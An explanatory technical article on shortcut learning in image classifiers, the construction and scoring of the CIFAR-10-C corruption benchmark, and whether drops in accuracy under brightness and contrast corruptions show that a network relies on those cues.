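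Simplicity bias is the tendency of standard training to find simple functions. For their artificial data, Shah and colleagues call a feature simpler if a decision boundary needs fewer straight pieces to get the best possible accuracy from it. They also tested networks on data where one feature allowed only 95% accuracy with a single straight boundary, while other features allowed 100% but needed four pieces. The networks still relied on the simple feature alone, which lowered their accuracy even on test data of the same kind as the training data.

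By this measure, brightness is as simple as a feature can be. Average brightness is a weighted sum of the pixel values, so one straight boundary separates bright images from dark ones. Contrast is less simple. A high-contrast image and its negative, in which light and dark are swapped, both have high contrast, but their average is a uniform grey with none. A straight boundary with both images on one side must have their average on that side too, so it can't separate high contrast from low contrast in general. Separating them requires at least one non-linear layer, which every network in these experiments has. Simplicity bias would therefore predict that networks rely more readily on brightness than on contrast, but the swap experiment doesn't test this because it reports only one average over ten corruptions.

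Later work disagrees on how extreme the bias is. *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data* (2024) also finds that networks trained on stacked digits and CIFAR-10 images rely mainly on the digits, and reports signs that training erases information about other features that the random starting weights contained. But *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026), which returns to the digit-and-vehicle task, describes a way to find networks that do use the vehicles. The method treats the leading components of a network's spectrum as its most important features. If this holds up, networks can represent the harder half of the image, but ordinary training leads them to ignore it.

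### Background first, then shape

A network can use a cue that only partly identifies the class. Du (2023), in *Hierarchical Simplicity Bias of Neural Networks*, inverted the MNIST training images of the digits 0 to 4 to make them black on white, and left 5 to 9 white on black. The background then narrows the answer to five digits, but the network still has to use the shape to choose among them.

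Du tested the network on all ten digits in both versions. It consistently classified digits on a white background as 0 to 4 and digits on a black background as 5 to 9. Within each group it used shape, so it mostly mistook a white-on-black 4 for a 9 and a white-on-black 3 for a 5, and made the reverse mistakes on white backgrounds. Shape was not hard to learn here, since even a linear classifier can nearly separate the ten digits. But 4 and 9 never shared a background in training, so the network could tell them apart there by background alone.

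Du describes this as a decision tree, in which the network checks the simplest feature first and uses a harder one only for the examples that remain. A simpler possible explanation is that the network just compares images with its training examples, which would produce the same mistakes without checking the background first. Inverting a digit changes the strokes as well as the background, and the training image most similar to a black-on-white 9, pixel for pixel, is probably a black-on-white 4.

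The same paper has a test closer to CIFAR-10-C. Du applied Gaussian noise to the training images of airplanes and automobiles, defocus blur to birds and cats, fog to deer and dogs, and brightening to frogs and horses, and left ships and trucks unchanged. When he applied each corruption to test images of all classes, most corruptions strongly influenced the network's answers, often shifting them toward the two classes that had that corruption in training. The choice between those two classes was not random, which suggests that the network was still using the object. Du notes that the pattern is harder to see than with the digits.

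### Predictivity and availability

The 0.95 and the 0.3 in the worked example stand for two properties of a feature. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) call them predictivity, which is how reliably a feature indicates the label, and availability, which is how easily a network can extract it from the input. They designed artificial data in which they could change one without changing the other.

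Each example starts as two numbers, one for the shortcut and one for the core feature. A feature's predictivity is the probability that the sign of its number matches the class. It is 0.9 for the core feature and at most 0.9 for the shortcut. The network's input is the sum of two vectors, each made by multiplying one of the numbers by a scale factor and a random direction in a 100-dimensional space. The scale factor sets the feature's availability. A larger factor makes the feature more prominent without making it more predictive.

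After training the network on 3,200 examples, they tested it on a grid of 900 combinations of the two numbers and measured how much more closely its answers followed the shortcut than the core feature. They then subtracted the same measure for a statistically optimal classifier. The subtraction matters because even the optimal classifier uses the shortcut to some extent when the shortcut carries extra information. The difference, called the shortcut bias, ranges from −1 to 1 and is 0 when the network uses the shortcut as much as the optimal classifier does.

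The networks relied more on the feature with the larger scale when both features were equally predictive. When the difference in scale was large enough, they relied more on the shortcut even when it was less predictive. One example network had a shortcut bias of 0.53. At a scale ratio of 64 and a shortcut predictivity of 0.85, the bias increased with the number of layers. It was also larger in networks with non-linear units than in linear ones.

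Hermann and colleagues derived a formula for how a feature's scale and predictivity trade off in a very wide network with one hidden layer of ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs. Approximately, the network relies more on the feature with the larger value of a · μ, where a is the scale and μ grows with predictivity. A predictivity of 0.9 corresponds to μ = 1.28, and 0.85 to μ = 1.04. The network would therefore rely more on the less predictive feature once its scale exceeded about 1.24 times that of the other. The formula gives little indication of how strong this preference would be in practice, because the difference between the features first appears in the ninth derivative of the sensitivity measure used.

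For images, Hermann and colleagues used size as the measure of availability. They trained a ResNet-18, a standard convolutional network, on images of a circle and a square whose colours each indicated the class. If the circle was large enough, the network was biased towards it even when its colour was less predictive than the square's.

A corruption covers the whole image, so in terms of area it is as available as a feature can be. Adding 0.2 to all 3,072 values of a grey CIFAR-10 image moves it a distance of 0.2 · √3072, or 11.1, in pixel space. Networks relied heavily on the white 4-by-4 square in the patch experiments, even though it changes only 48 values by at most 1 each, for a distance of at most 6.9.

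Making a corruption stronger should then make the shortcut worse, and Nam and colleagues found that it did. At 99% alignment, accuracy on the unbiased test set fell from 35.4% with the mildest of four levels of corruption to 22.7% with the strongest. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of availability, though, because a stronger corruption also makes the object harder to recognise.

### Where the explanations disagree

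Hermann and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, linear networks have no bias towards the more available feature, while Bayat and colleagues prove that a linear model can rely on the cue almost completely. Both results can be true because the data differ. Hermann and colleagues' inputs contain only the two features, so a linear model cannot memorise exceptions. Bayat and colleagues add many dimensions of noise that differ for every example, which makes memorisation possible. It is still unclear how much of the shortcut learning in a real network comes from its non-linear layers and how much from memorisation. An experiment that varied both at once could separate them.

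Availability is also hard to measure outside artificial datasets. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) measures it from the training process and finds that it rises as the shortcut's correlation with the label increases, so this kind of measure partly reflects predictivity. The measure also failed on Waterbirds when there were several shortcuts, because it couldn't detect one that the network learned later than another.

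Simplicity bias isn't always harmful. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) compares optimisers, the procedures that turn gradients into parameter changes, on MNIST digits with an added pixel that predicts the class. Plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) favours the dominant feature. When the pixel was faint, that feature was the digit, so SGD could do better than the newer optimiser Muon. When the pixel was bright, SGD favoured the pixel, and Muon did better by learning both features at the same time. The effect of an optimiser therefore depends on which feature is more prominent in the data, and a ranking of optimisers obtained with strong corruptions may reverse with mild ones.

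Most of this evidence comes from images that researchers assembled from parts. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, explain that experimenters use datasets such as coloured or stacked digits, whose features are obvious, because there is no general, rigorous definition of a feature. Du warns that such extreme behaviour may be hard to observe in practice.

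In experiments closer to ordinary photographs, Hermann and colleagues trained networks to predict the label "attractive" for photographs of celebrities, while varying how often it went with smiling. As the link became stronger, accuracy on faces where the two disagreed fell much further than it would for an optimal classifier. In Waterbirds, they made the background less available by removing parts of it, turning it grey, adding noise or filtering out its fine detail. Each change made the networks rely more on the bird. These results support the role of availability, but the researchers still chose the competing features in advance.

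### Frequency shortcuts

Another line of work looks for shortcuts in an image's frequencies, without naming a visible cue beforehand. Any image can be written as a sum of waves. Low-frequency waves carry broad areas of light and dark, and high-frequency ones carry edges and fine texture. Each corruption changes these waves differently. Brightening mainly raises the zero-frequency component, which is the average pixel value. Lowering the contrast to a fraction c of its original value leaves that component unchanged and multiplies all the others by c. Blur weakens the high frequencies, and pixel noise adds to them.

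A frequency shortcut is a small set of frequencies from which a network can recognise a class. Wang, Veldhuis and Strisciuglio (2025), in *Do ImageNet-trained models learn shortcuts?*, searched for such sets in networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They divided the frequencies into patches and repeatedly filtered the images to keep only a random 60% of the patches. For each class they selected the sets that gave the network the lowest loss, then sampled smaller patches from those sets. After six rounds, about 5% of the frequencies remained. If the network still recognised more than a chosen share of a class's images from these alone, they counted the class as having a shortcut.

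They found such classes in both convolutional networks and transformers. The frequencies mostly corresponded to texture. Reliance on these frequencies was associated with good accuracy on altered test images that kept the texture, and with poor accuracy on drawings, cartoons and other renditions that did not.

This shows that natural photographs contain easy partial solutions and that networks learn them, but finding a set of frequencies that is enough for recognition is weaker evidence of a shortcut than breaking a correlation. A zebra's coat texture, for example, is a good reason to call it a zebra, and a network that recognises the texture may also have learned the animal's shape. The share of a class's filtered images that the network recognises can also mislead, because a network that answers "frog" for almost any image filtered in a certain way would label the filtered frogs correctly.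 Applying the same filter to the other classes and counting the false "frog" answers would distinguish that case from a real frequency cue for frogs.

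## How is CIFAR-10-C built and scored?

CIFAR-10-C applies every corruption to all classes equally, whereas Nam and colleagues gave each class its own corruption. Hendrycks and Dietterich designed CIFAR-10-C in the same way as the larger ImageNet-C, but did not use exactly the same corruption strengths. Both datasets contain only test images.

### Fifteen corruptions at five severities

The corruptions belong to four families. Each family has one extra corruption for validation, which researchers can use to tune a method before the test.

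| Family | Test corruptions | Validation corruption |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian noise, shot noise, impulse noise | Speckle noise |
| Blur | Defocus blur, frosted glass blur, motion blur, zoom blur | Gaussian blur |
| Weather | Snow, frost, fog, brightness | Spatter |
| Digital | Contrast, elastic transformation, pixelation, JPEG compression | Saturation |

Shot noise imitates the random variation that occurs because light arrives as separate particles, and impulse noise sets scattered pixels to extreme values. An elastic transformation stretches or squeezes small regions of the image. Spatter imitates rain or mud on the lens. Brightness counts as a weather corruption because it varies with daylight.

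With five severities per corruption, each test image has 75 corrupted versions. According to *CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-10-P* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019), each corruption has one file of 50,000 images, which starts with the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images at severity 1 and ends with the same images at severity 5. All the image files share one label file. The same 1,000 frogs and 1,000 trucks therefore appear under every corruption at every severity.

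Hendrycks and Dietterich added random variation within each severity where possible, so each foggy image, for example, has its own fog pattern. Brightness and contrast have no random part, so every image at a given severity gets the same constant. In their notes on the code, they strongly recommend testing on the stored images instead of recomputing the corruptions, so that everyone tests on the same pixels. The stored ImageNet-C images, including the brightened ones, are lightly compressed JPEG files.

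### What a network may train on

The benchmark is meant to measure how well a network copes with corruptions it has never seen. People do this easily, for instance when a photo app adds a new filter. Hendrycks and Dietterich ask researchers not to train on the test corruptions, and to say so clearly if they do, because such training would make a network seem more robust than it is. They cite earlier work in which fine-tuning a network on one type of blur did not make it cope with other types.

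The rule allows cropping, mirroring and distortions outside the benchmark, such as uniform noise. But uniform noise looks a lot like the benchmark's Gaussian noise, so the boundary isn't sharp. *Stylized Synthetic Augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness* (2025) applies the rule strictly to one of the methods it compares. That method adds random noise to patches of the training images, and the paper leaves out every noise type that occurs in the corrupted test sets. The same problem arises for brightness and contrast, because many training recipes change both at random, which is very close to applying two of the 15 corruptions during training.

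### The brightness and contrast settings

The table gives the constant that the brightness corruption adds to a pixel's value and the factor c by which the contrast corruption shrinks a pixel's distance from the mean. Both come from YAMLE's copy of the code, and the changes listed at the top of that copy don't affect either formula.

| Severity | Brightness constant, CIFAR-10-C | Contrast factor, CIFAR-10-C | Brightness constant, ImageNet-C | Contrast factor, ImageNet-C |
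|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 0.15 | 0.40 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 5 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.5 | 0.05 |

Take a brown pixel (0.60, 0.40, 0.20) in an image where the mean of each colour channel is 0.5.

| Corruption | Severity 1 | Severity 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness | (0.65, 0.43, 0.22) | (0.90, 0.60, 0.30) |
| Contrast | (0.575, 0.425, 0.275) | (0.515, 0.485, 0.455) |

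At severity 5, brightening turns the brown into a light orange. Lowering the contrast turns it almost grey, because the difference between its red and blue values shrinks from 0.40 to 0.06.

Severity levels don't match between CIFAR-10-C and ImageNet-C, so a reported severity is hard to interpret without the name of the dataset. The strongest brightening in CIFAR-10-C uses the same constant as severity 3 in ImageNet-C, and severity 3 for contrast in CIFAR-10-C equals the mildest loss of contrast in ImageNet-C.

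All the brightness constants are positive, so the brightness test only brightens images. A network that classifies every dark picture as a cat could therefore still do well on it. All the contrast factors are below 1, so the contrast test only lowers contrast, although Hendrycks and Dietterich note that contrast in real photographs can be high or low.

Other corruptions also change brightness and contrast. The code for fog adds a cloud pattern to the image and then scales the result down to fit the original range. At severity 5, for an image whose brightest value is 1, the pattern reaches 1.5 and the code divides the sum by 2.5, which leaves the original picture with 40% of its contrast. Frost at the same severity multiplies the picture by 0.75 before adding the ice. A network that does poorly on low-contrast images is therefore likely to lose accuracy on several corruptions.

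### Corruption error

To score a classifier f on ImageNet-C, Hendrycks and Dietterich start from E(f, s, c), the share of images that f gets wrong under corruption c at severity s. Some corruptions are much harder than others, so they divide by the errors of AlexNet, a convolutional network from 2012. The result is the corruption error (CE):

CE(f, c) = Σₛ E(f, s, c) / Σₛ E(AlexNet, s, c)

The sums cover the five severities. Papers usually give the ratio as a percentage, so AlexNet scores 100 on every corruption by definition. The mean corruption error (mCE) is the average of the 15 corruption errors.

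A network can get a low corruption error just by being more accurate in general. The relative corruption error subtracts each network's error on clean images, so that only the additional errors count:

relative CE(f, c) = Σₛ [E(f, s, c) − E(f, clean)] / Σₛ [E(AlexNet, s, c) − E(AlexNet, clean)]

AlexNet misclassified 56.5% of the brightened images on average. ResNet-50, a 50-layer convolutional network, has a brightness CE of 57, so it misclassified about 0.57 · 56.5 = 32.2%. On clean images, the error rates were 43.5% for AlexNet and 23.9% for ResNet-50. Brightening therefore added 13.0 points to AlexNet's error and 8.3 points to ResNet-50's, for a relative CE of 8.3/13.0, or 64%. The published value is 62, and the difference comes from rounding the brightness CE to 57. The table shows the same calculation for contrast and JPEG compression.

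| | Brightness | Contrast | JPEG compression |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, average error | 56.5% | 85.3% | 60.7% |
| ResNet-50, average error (calculated) | 32.2% | 60.6% | 46.7% |
| ResNet-50, corruption error | 57 | 71 | 77 |
| AlexNet, added error | 13.0 points | 41.8 points | 17.2 points |
| ResNet-50, added error (calculated) | 8.3 points | 36.7 points | 22.8 points |
| ResNet-50, relative corruption error | 62 | 89 | 132 |

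Corruption errors of 57 and 71 look fairly similar, but lowering the contrast added more than four times as many errors as brightening did. Dividing by AlexNet's errors hides this difference because low contrast was hard for AlexNet too. The division is meant to adjust for how hard each corruption is, but it makes the CE a poor guide to how much a particular corruption harms a network. The two measures can also disagree, as in the JPEG column. ResNet-50 misclassified fewer compressed images than AlexNet did, but compression added more errors to ResNet-50's clean score than to AlexNet's.

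Across all corruptions, ResNet-50 had an mCE of 76.7 and a relative mCE of 105.0. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded in 2019 that robustness had barely changed between AlexNet and ResNet, and that the newer networks did better on corrupted images mostly because they did better on all images. Brightness was an exception, since ResNet-50's relative CE of 62 means that it lost clearly less accuracy than AlexNet.

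These scores are now mainly of historical interest. By August 2022, the best mCE for a ResNet-50 on Hendrycks and Dietterich's list was 53.6, with a clean error of 24.2%. That clean error is almost the same as in 2019, so better general accuracy can't explain the improvement.

Hendrycks and Dietterich's definition of robustness weights corruptions by how often they occur in the world, but the mCE is an average that weights all 15 equally. Three of the 15 are types of noise and only one is brightness, so noise counts three times as much as brightness, however often cameras produce either.

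### What papers mean by a CIFAR-10-C score

Papers on CIFAR-10-C usually leave out the division by AlexNet's errors and report the plain mean error, or 100% minus that, the mean accuracy:

mean error = (1/75) · Σ꜀ Σₛ E(f, s, c)

This number is easier to understand, but hard corruptions dominate it. It also comes in several versions that papers don't always distinguish:

- *The number of corruptions.* Some papers include the four validation corruptions in the average. Both *Deep Positive-Negative Prototypes for Adversarially Robust Discriminative Prototypical Learning* (2025) and *Combined Image Data Augmentations diminish the benefits of Adaptive Label Smoothing* (2025) average over all 19. For AlexNet on ImageNet-C, this would lower the mean error from 78.9% to 78.1%. It also means that these four corruptions are no longer separate from the test.
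- *The severities.* Papers on adapting a network during testing often use severity 5 only, as *Conformal Uncertainty Indicator for Continual Test-Time Adaptation* (2025) does.
- *The name.* *Spatially Grounded Concept-Based Image Classification* (2025) labels its CIFAR-10-C results "mCE", but they are plain errors averaged over the severities: 24.0% for brightness and 25.7% for contrast. By contrast, *AR2* (2025) gives a corruption error of 166.0% for Gaussian noise after ordinary fine-tuning. No network can misclassify more than 100% of the images, so this must be a ratio to a baseline.

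A "30% error" on CIFAR-10-C can therefore mean that the network misclassified 30% of all corrupted images, 30% of the most strongly corrupted ones, or 30% as many as another network.

### Brightness and contrast at severity 5

Many published tables with a separate score for each corruption come from research on test-time adaptation, in which a network adjusts to the test images without seeing their labels. The networks are usually WideResNets, which are ResNets with more channels per layer. WideResNet-28-10 has 28 layers and ten times the basic width, and WideResNet-40-2 has 40 layers and twice the basic width.

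The table shows error rates at severity 5 from *Improving Test-Time Adaptation via Shift-agnostic Weight Regularization and Nearest Source Prototypes* (2022). TENT is a common adaptation method that adjusts some of the network's parameters to make its predictions on the test images more confident. The last column gives results for the paper's own method.

| Corruption | WideResNet-40-2, not adapted | WideResNet-28-10, TENT | WideResNet-28-10, 2022 method |
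|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 28.8% | 24.8% | 20.1% |
| Shot noise | 23.0% | 23.5% | 18.4% |
| Impulse noise | 26.2% | 33.1% | 26.2% |
| Defocus blur | 9.5% | 11.9% | 10.8% |
| Glass blur | 20.6% | 31.8% | 28.9% |
| Motion blur | 10.6% | 13.7% | 12.1% |
| Zoom blur | 9.3% | 10.8% | 10.2% |
| Snow | 14.2% | 15.9% | 13.7% |
| Frost | 15.3% | 16.2% | 13.9% |
| Fog | 17.5% | 13.7% | 11.1% |
| Brightness | 7.6% | 7.9% | 7.6% |
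| Contrast | 20.9% | 12.0% | 8.8% |
| Elastic transformation | 14.7% | 22.0% | 20.2% |
| Pixelation | 41.3% | 17.3% | 14.2% |
| JPEG compression | 14.7% | 24.2% | 19.4% |
| Mean | 18.3% | 18.6% | 15.7% |

Brightness is the easiest corruption in all three columns, even at its highest severity. Contrast is the fifth hardest for the network without adaptation but among the four easiest for the adapted networks. *Singular Value Penalization and Semantic Data Augmentation for Fully Test-Time Adaptation* (2023) reports similar errors for its own adaptation method, 7.7% on brightness and 10.5% on contrast.

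The networks differ in more than adaptation, so comparing the columns doesn't isolate its effect. But adaptation should help with contrast, because these methods can re-estimate the mean and spread of the network's internal values from the current batch of test images. If every image in the batch has lost the same share of its contrast, the new estimates cancel much of the loss, as standardising each image with its own statistics would. This advantage depends on testing one corruption at a time, and an ordinary classifier that gets single images doesn't have it.

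The first column doesn't show how an ordinarily trained network would do, either. Its mean error at severity 5 is 18.3%, well below the 26.5% that a standard WideResNet-28-10 averages over *all* severities. The 26.5% figure comes from *RobustBench*, by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, a public leaderboard with downloadable models. The network in the first column is probably the leaderboard's WideResNet-40-2 trained with AugMix, a method that mixes several altered copies of each training image. *RobustBench* lists that network's mean error over all severities as 11.2%. If it is the same network, its error is about seven points higher at severity 5 than averaged over all severities.

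Croce and colleagues also tested the standard WideResNet-28-10 on 1,000 images with fog at severity 5. It misclassified 25.6% of them, about twice the error of the adapted networks in the table.

### The leaderboard

RobustBench ranks CIFAR-10-C models by mean accuracy over the 15 test corruptions and all five severities. In May 2026, an entry from 2021 still led the table of downloadable models, and none of the dated entries was newer than 2022. The table here shows a selection.

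| Model | Clean accuracy | CIFAR-10-C accuracy | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of compressed networks (2021), ranked first | 96.56% | 92.78% | 3.78 points |
| Single compressed network (2021), ranked second | 96.66% | 90.94% | 5.72 points |
| ResNeXt-29 with AugMix (2020), ranked fifth | 95.83% | 89.09% | 6.74 points |
| ResNet-18 with PRIME augmentation (2021), ranked sixth | 93.06% | 89.05% | 4.01 points |
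| Standard WideResNet-28-10, ranked last | 94.78% | 73.46% | 21.32 points |

The benchmark still separates ordinary training from training designed for robustness, with 19 points between the first entry and the last. It is much less useful for ranking the good models, since those ranked fourth to tenth are within 1.4 points of one another. With 10,000 test images, a score near 89% has a standard error of up to 0.3 points from the choice of images alone, so the 0.04-point gap between fifth and sixth place is too small to rank those two models. The leading model loses less than four points to the corruptions, which leaves little room for improvement.

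Models have more room to improve on CIFAR-100-C and ImageNet-C than on CIFAR-10-C. On CIFAR-100-C, which has 100 classes, the best model in the same collection gets 71.08% accuracy, nearly nine points below its accuracy on clean images. On ImageNet-C, the best model gets 67.55%, almost 14 points below its clean accuracy, while a standard ResNet-50 gets 39.48% and AlexNet gets 21.12%.

Few recent CIFAR-10-C scores can be compared with the leaderboard. *Deep Positive-Negative Prototypes* reports an improvement of 0.57 points in mean accuracy, but only over other networks trained to resist adversarial attacks, which are tiny pixel changes chosen to cause a mistake. *AR2* reports a corruption error of 30.4%, against 82.0% for ordinary fine-tuning, on a scale with a different baseline. The errors in *Spatially Grounded Concept-Based Image Classification* average 35.8%, worse than the standard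 network on the leaderboard, but that paper is about making classifiers easier to interpret and presents these numbers as supplementary evidence. *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive* (2026) uses the benchmark to compare existing adaptation methods under different corruption conditions. None of these results shows that a model has beaten 92.78% under the leaderboard's rules, though one that nobody submitted could have.

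A method might also score high because it suits these 15 corruptions in particular. Croce and colleagues give this as one reason for adding a second corruption test for ImageNet in May 2022. That test has 12 corruptions, including low light and camera flash, so it covers darkness as well as brightness. *Stylized Synthetic Augmentation* reports results on both the original corruptions and a second set called C̄.

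A more basic limitation of the ranking is that brightness and contrast affect it less than corruptions that cause more errors. In the WideResNet-40-2 column above, brightness accounts for under 3% of all errors and contrast for under 8%, while pixelation alone accounts for 15%. A method that reduced errors only on brightness-corrupted images would hardly move up the leaderboard.

A model with a higher average can do worse on a particular corruption. Croce and colleagues note that training against adversarial attacks improves mean accuracy on CIFAR-10-C. But under fog at severity 5, three networks trained this way classified 22.0% to 38.8% of the images correctly, compared with 74.4% for the standard network. The RobustBench project keeps a separate file with each CIFAR-10 model's score for every corruption and severity, which is more useful than the ranking for checking brightness and contrast.

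## Does a drop on CIFAR-10-C show that a model relies on brightness or contrast?

There is a reasonable case that it does. Hendrycks and Dietterich end their introduction by looking forward to networks that "do not rely on spurious correlations or cues inessential to the object's class". Brightness is such a cue, and if a network changes its answer when a picture gets brighter, brightness must have affected the answer. *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues, 2019) suggests a mechanism. Photographs contain many features that correlate with the class, and a network that uses a fragile one will fail when a corruption disturbs that feature.

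The weak point in this argument is that brightness can affect an answer without serving as evidence for any class. At least four causes can lower accuracy on corrupted images:

- The corruption destroys information about the object, so no classifier could do as well as before.
- The corruption changes the typical size of the numbers inside the network, and the later layers are not set up for the new range.
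- The network depends on fine detail, such as texture, which the corruption removes or drowns out.
- The network uses the corruption itself as evidence for a class, for example by answering "airplane" because the image is bright.

A model relies on brightness or contrast only if it uses a change in either one as evidence for a class. A model that depends on fine detail may also be using a shortcut, but its cue is the detail itself.

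### Two networks with the same score

CIFAR-10-C applies the same corruptions to every class, so a network that uses brightness as evidence for one class becomes more accurate on that class and less accurate on the others when tested on brightened images.

Suppose a network separates cats from trucks by adding up its evidence for "truck". On clean images the total averages +2 for trucks and −2 for cats, with a standard deviation of 1 for each, and the network answers "truck" if the total is above 0. If the network counts brightness as evidence for "truck", brightening every image raises all the totals, say by 1. If it doesn't, but brightening makes the object harder to make out, the averages might move towards zero instead, say to +1.4 and −1.4. If the totals are normally distributed, the accuracies are as follows.

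| | Cats | Trucks | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 97.7% | 97.7% | 97.7% |
| Brightened, brightness counts as evidence for "truck" | 84.1% | 99.9% | 92.0% |
| Brightened, weaker evidence from the object | 91.9% | 91.9% | 91.9% |

The average accuracy, which is what papers report, is almost the same in both cases. Accuracy per class differs between the two networks here, and anybody who has a network's predictions on CIFAR-10-C can calculate it. But an uneven pattern across classes doesn't prove that a network relies on a brightness shortcut. Brightening may wash out pale fur sooner than dark tyres, and then accuracy would fall more on cats than on trucks even if the network never used brightness as evidence.

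### How much information does the corruption destroy?

Strong brightening destroys information. In *Impact of Light and Shadow on Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, Hu, Shi and colleagues (2023) tested six networks on 50,000 ImageNet images at 24 altered brightness levels, without linking brightness to class. They multiplied every colour value by a factor between 0.5 and 2.9 and capped the results at 255, the maximum in an ordinary image file. At a factor of 2.9, every value of 88 or more becomes 255, so most of the detail in the lighter half of a picture disappears. ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 85.75% on the original images to 53.92% at this factor.

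The milder levels show that lost information can't be the only cause. Halving all the values loses almost no information beyond some rounding, yet ResNet-50's accuracy fell by 5.8 points. Doubling them, which turns everything from 128 upwards into 255, lowered it by 14.1 points. The cut-off may account for much of the difference, though a network could also just classify dark images better than bright ones. The exact sizes of these drops may be unreliable. AlexNet got 71.6% of the unaltered images right here but only 56.5% in Hendrycks and Dietterich's tests, so some of the images probably came from the training set.

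If a network still does well on the corrupted images in CIFAR-10-C, that limits how much information the corruption could have removed. Yin and colleagues trained six versions of WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-10. Two of them received filtered images, one without the fine detail (low-pass) and the other without the broad areas of light and dark (high-pass). Another used AutoAugment, a mixture of image transformations chosen for good accuracy on clean images, from which they removed the brightness and contrast changes. The table gives accuracies averaged over the five severities.

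| Training | Clean | Brightness | Contrast | Gaussian blur | Pixelation | Shot noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96.3% | 94.9% | 82.3% | 72.7% | 73.2% | 67.7% |
| With added Gaussian noise | 93.7% | 92.4% | 57.0% | 79.1% | 89.8% | 92.3% |
| Against adversarial attacks | 87.3% | 87.1% | 77.0% | 82.1% | 85.3% | 82.8% |
| With a low-pass filter | 92.4% | 90.0% | 69.2% | 89.3% | 91.6% | 74.5% |
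| With a high-pass filter | 93.8% | 92.8% | 78.1% | 64.5% | 62.3% | 53.7% |
| With AutoAugment | 96.9% | 96.4% | 95.3% | 88.4% | 70.7% | 78.3% |

Lower contrast reduced the ordinary network's accuracy by 14.0 points, but the AutoAugment network's by only 1.7. Both were tested on equally degraded images, so nearly all the information needed to recognise the objects was still there. Some is lost at the highest severity, where shrinking the contrast to 15% reduces the 256 possible values of a colour to about 39, and pixels that differed by up to six levels can become identical. Averaged over the severities, though, this lost information explains very little of the ordinary network's drop in accuracy.

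### Recomputing the batch-normalisation statistics

Most convolutional networks contain batch normalisation, a step that keeps the numbers passing between layers in a standard range. For each feature, such as the output of one filter, it computes

normalised value = (z − μ) / σ

where z is the feature's value and μ and σ are its mean and standard deviation. (Two learned constants then rescale and shift the result.) During training, the network estimates μ and σ from the current batch of images. At test time it normally uses fixed values estimated over the whole training set.

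Suppose a filter detects edges, and its output on clean images has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A clear edge gives an output of 2. If the contrast of every image drops to 15%, the same edge gives 0.3. The edge is still in the image, but a unit in the next layer that responds only to values above 1 will not respond to it, because the network is still dividing by the standard deviation from clean images. If the network recomputes the standard deviation from the low-contrast images, it gets 0.15, and 0.3 / 0.15 is 2 again.

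Schneider, Rusak and colleagues (2020), in *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation*, tried this repair on ImageNet-C. They kept the weights fixed and replaced the stored statistics with ones computed from unlabelled images that all had the same corruption at the same severity. ResNet-50's mean corruption error fell from 76.7 to 62.2, and its accuracy rose from 39.2% to 50.7%. The repair helped all 25 standard ImageNet models they tried, often lowering mean corruption error by around ten points. Benz, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Revisiting Batch Normalization for Improving Corruption Robustness*, independently found nearly the same gain in ResNet-50's accuracy, from 39.2% to 48.7%, using statistics from only a few images, such as 32.

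With very few test images, the new estimates are unreliable, so Schneider and colleagues mixed them with the old ones:

μ = N/(N + n) · μ(training) + n/(N + n) · μ(test)

Here n is the number of test images, and N is how many images the training statistics count for. The same formula applies to the variance. With N = 16 and a single test image, the test image's statistics have a weight of only 1/17, but the mean corruption error still fell to 71.4.

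The effect seems to be larger on CIFAR-10-C. In *Tent*, Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues (2020) found that recomputing the normalisation statistics cut a 26-layer ResNet's average error at severity 5 by more than half, from 40.8% to 17.3%. The full TENT method lowered it to 14.3%, but it also adjusts the learned constants of the normalisation step, so this further gain isn't evidence about the statistics alone.

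These figures are averages over 15 corruptions. The severity-5 errors for contrast, 20.9% without adaptation and 12.0% with TENT, come from different networks, so the difference between them doesn't measure the effect of adaptation. Schneider and colleagues found that the statistics of ResNet-50's layers changed most near the beginning and end of the network. They suggest that the early changes reflect superficial differences such as brightness and contrast, which are easy to correct, and that the late changes reflect more complicated damage to the image.

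Because the weights stayed the same, Schneider and colleagues conclude that the features the network mostly depended on were still present in the corrupted images. If the corruption had wiped them out, new statistics couldn't have brought them back. Recomputation helped only slightly on ObjectNet, a collection of photographs of objects from unusual viewpoints and on unusual backgrounds, and not at all on ImageNet-A, a set of natural photographs that ResNet-50 nearly always gets wrong. The researchers infer that the main problem on these two datasets is the features the networks have learned to use.

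However, they go too far when they conclude that the change in means and variances can explain *most* of the loss on corrupted images. ResNet-50 classifies 76.1% of clean ImageNet images correctly, and the corruptions lower its accuracy by 36.9 points. Recomputing the means and variances restored 11.5 of those points, a little under a third. The benefit also depends on the network. Recomputation made almost no difference for a large ResNeXt-101 pretrained on 3.5 billion Instagram images (51.7 before and 51.6 after), so that network's remaining errors must have some other cause.

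There is a second limit to what this repair can prove, and it matters more for shortcuts. Let a network score an image by

s = w · (b − μ) + o

where b is the brightness of the image, μ the average brightness that the network subtracts, w the weight it gives to brightness as evidence for a class, and o the evidence from the object. Brightening every image by d adds w · d to every score. If the network then recomputes the average, μ also rises by d, and the two changes cancel. The repair works whatever the value of w. So when accuracy recovers, we learn that the object's features survived, but we don't learn that the network wasn't using brightness as evidence.

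This cancellation works only if all the images in a batch have changed in the same way. As a control, Schneider and colleagues mixed the corruptions and severities of ImageNet-C together before recomputing the statistics. ResNet-50's error was 61.1% without recomputation and 60.9% with it. A test set in which every class appears at every brightness is similarly mixed, so recomputation would probably do little for a network with a real brightness shortcut.

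### Dependence on fine detail

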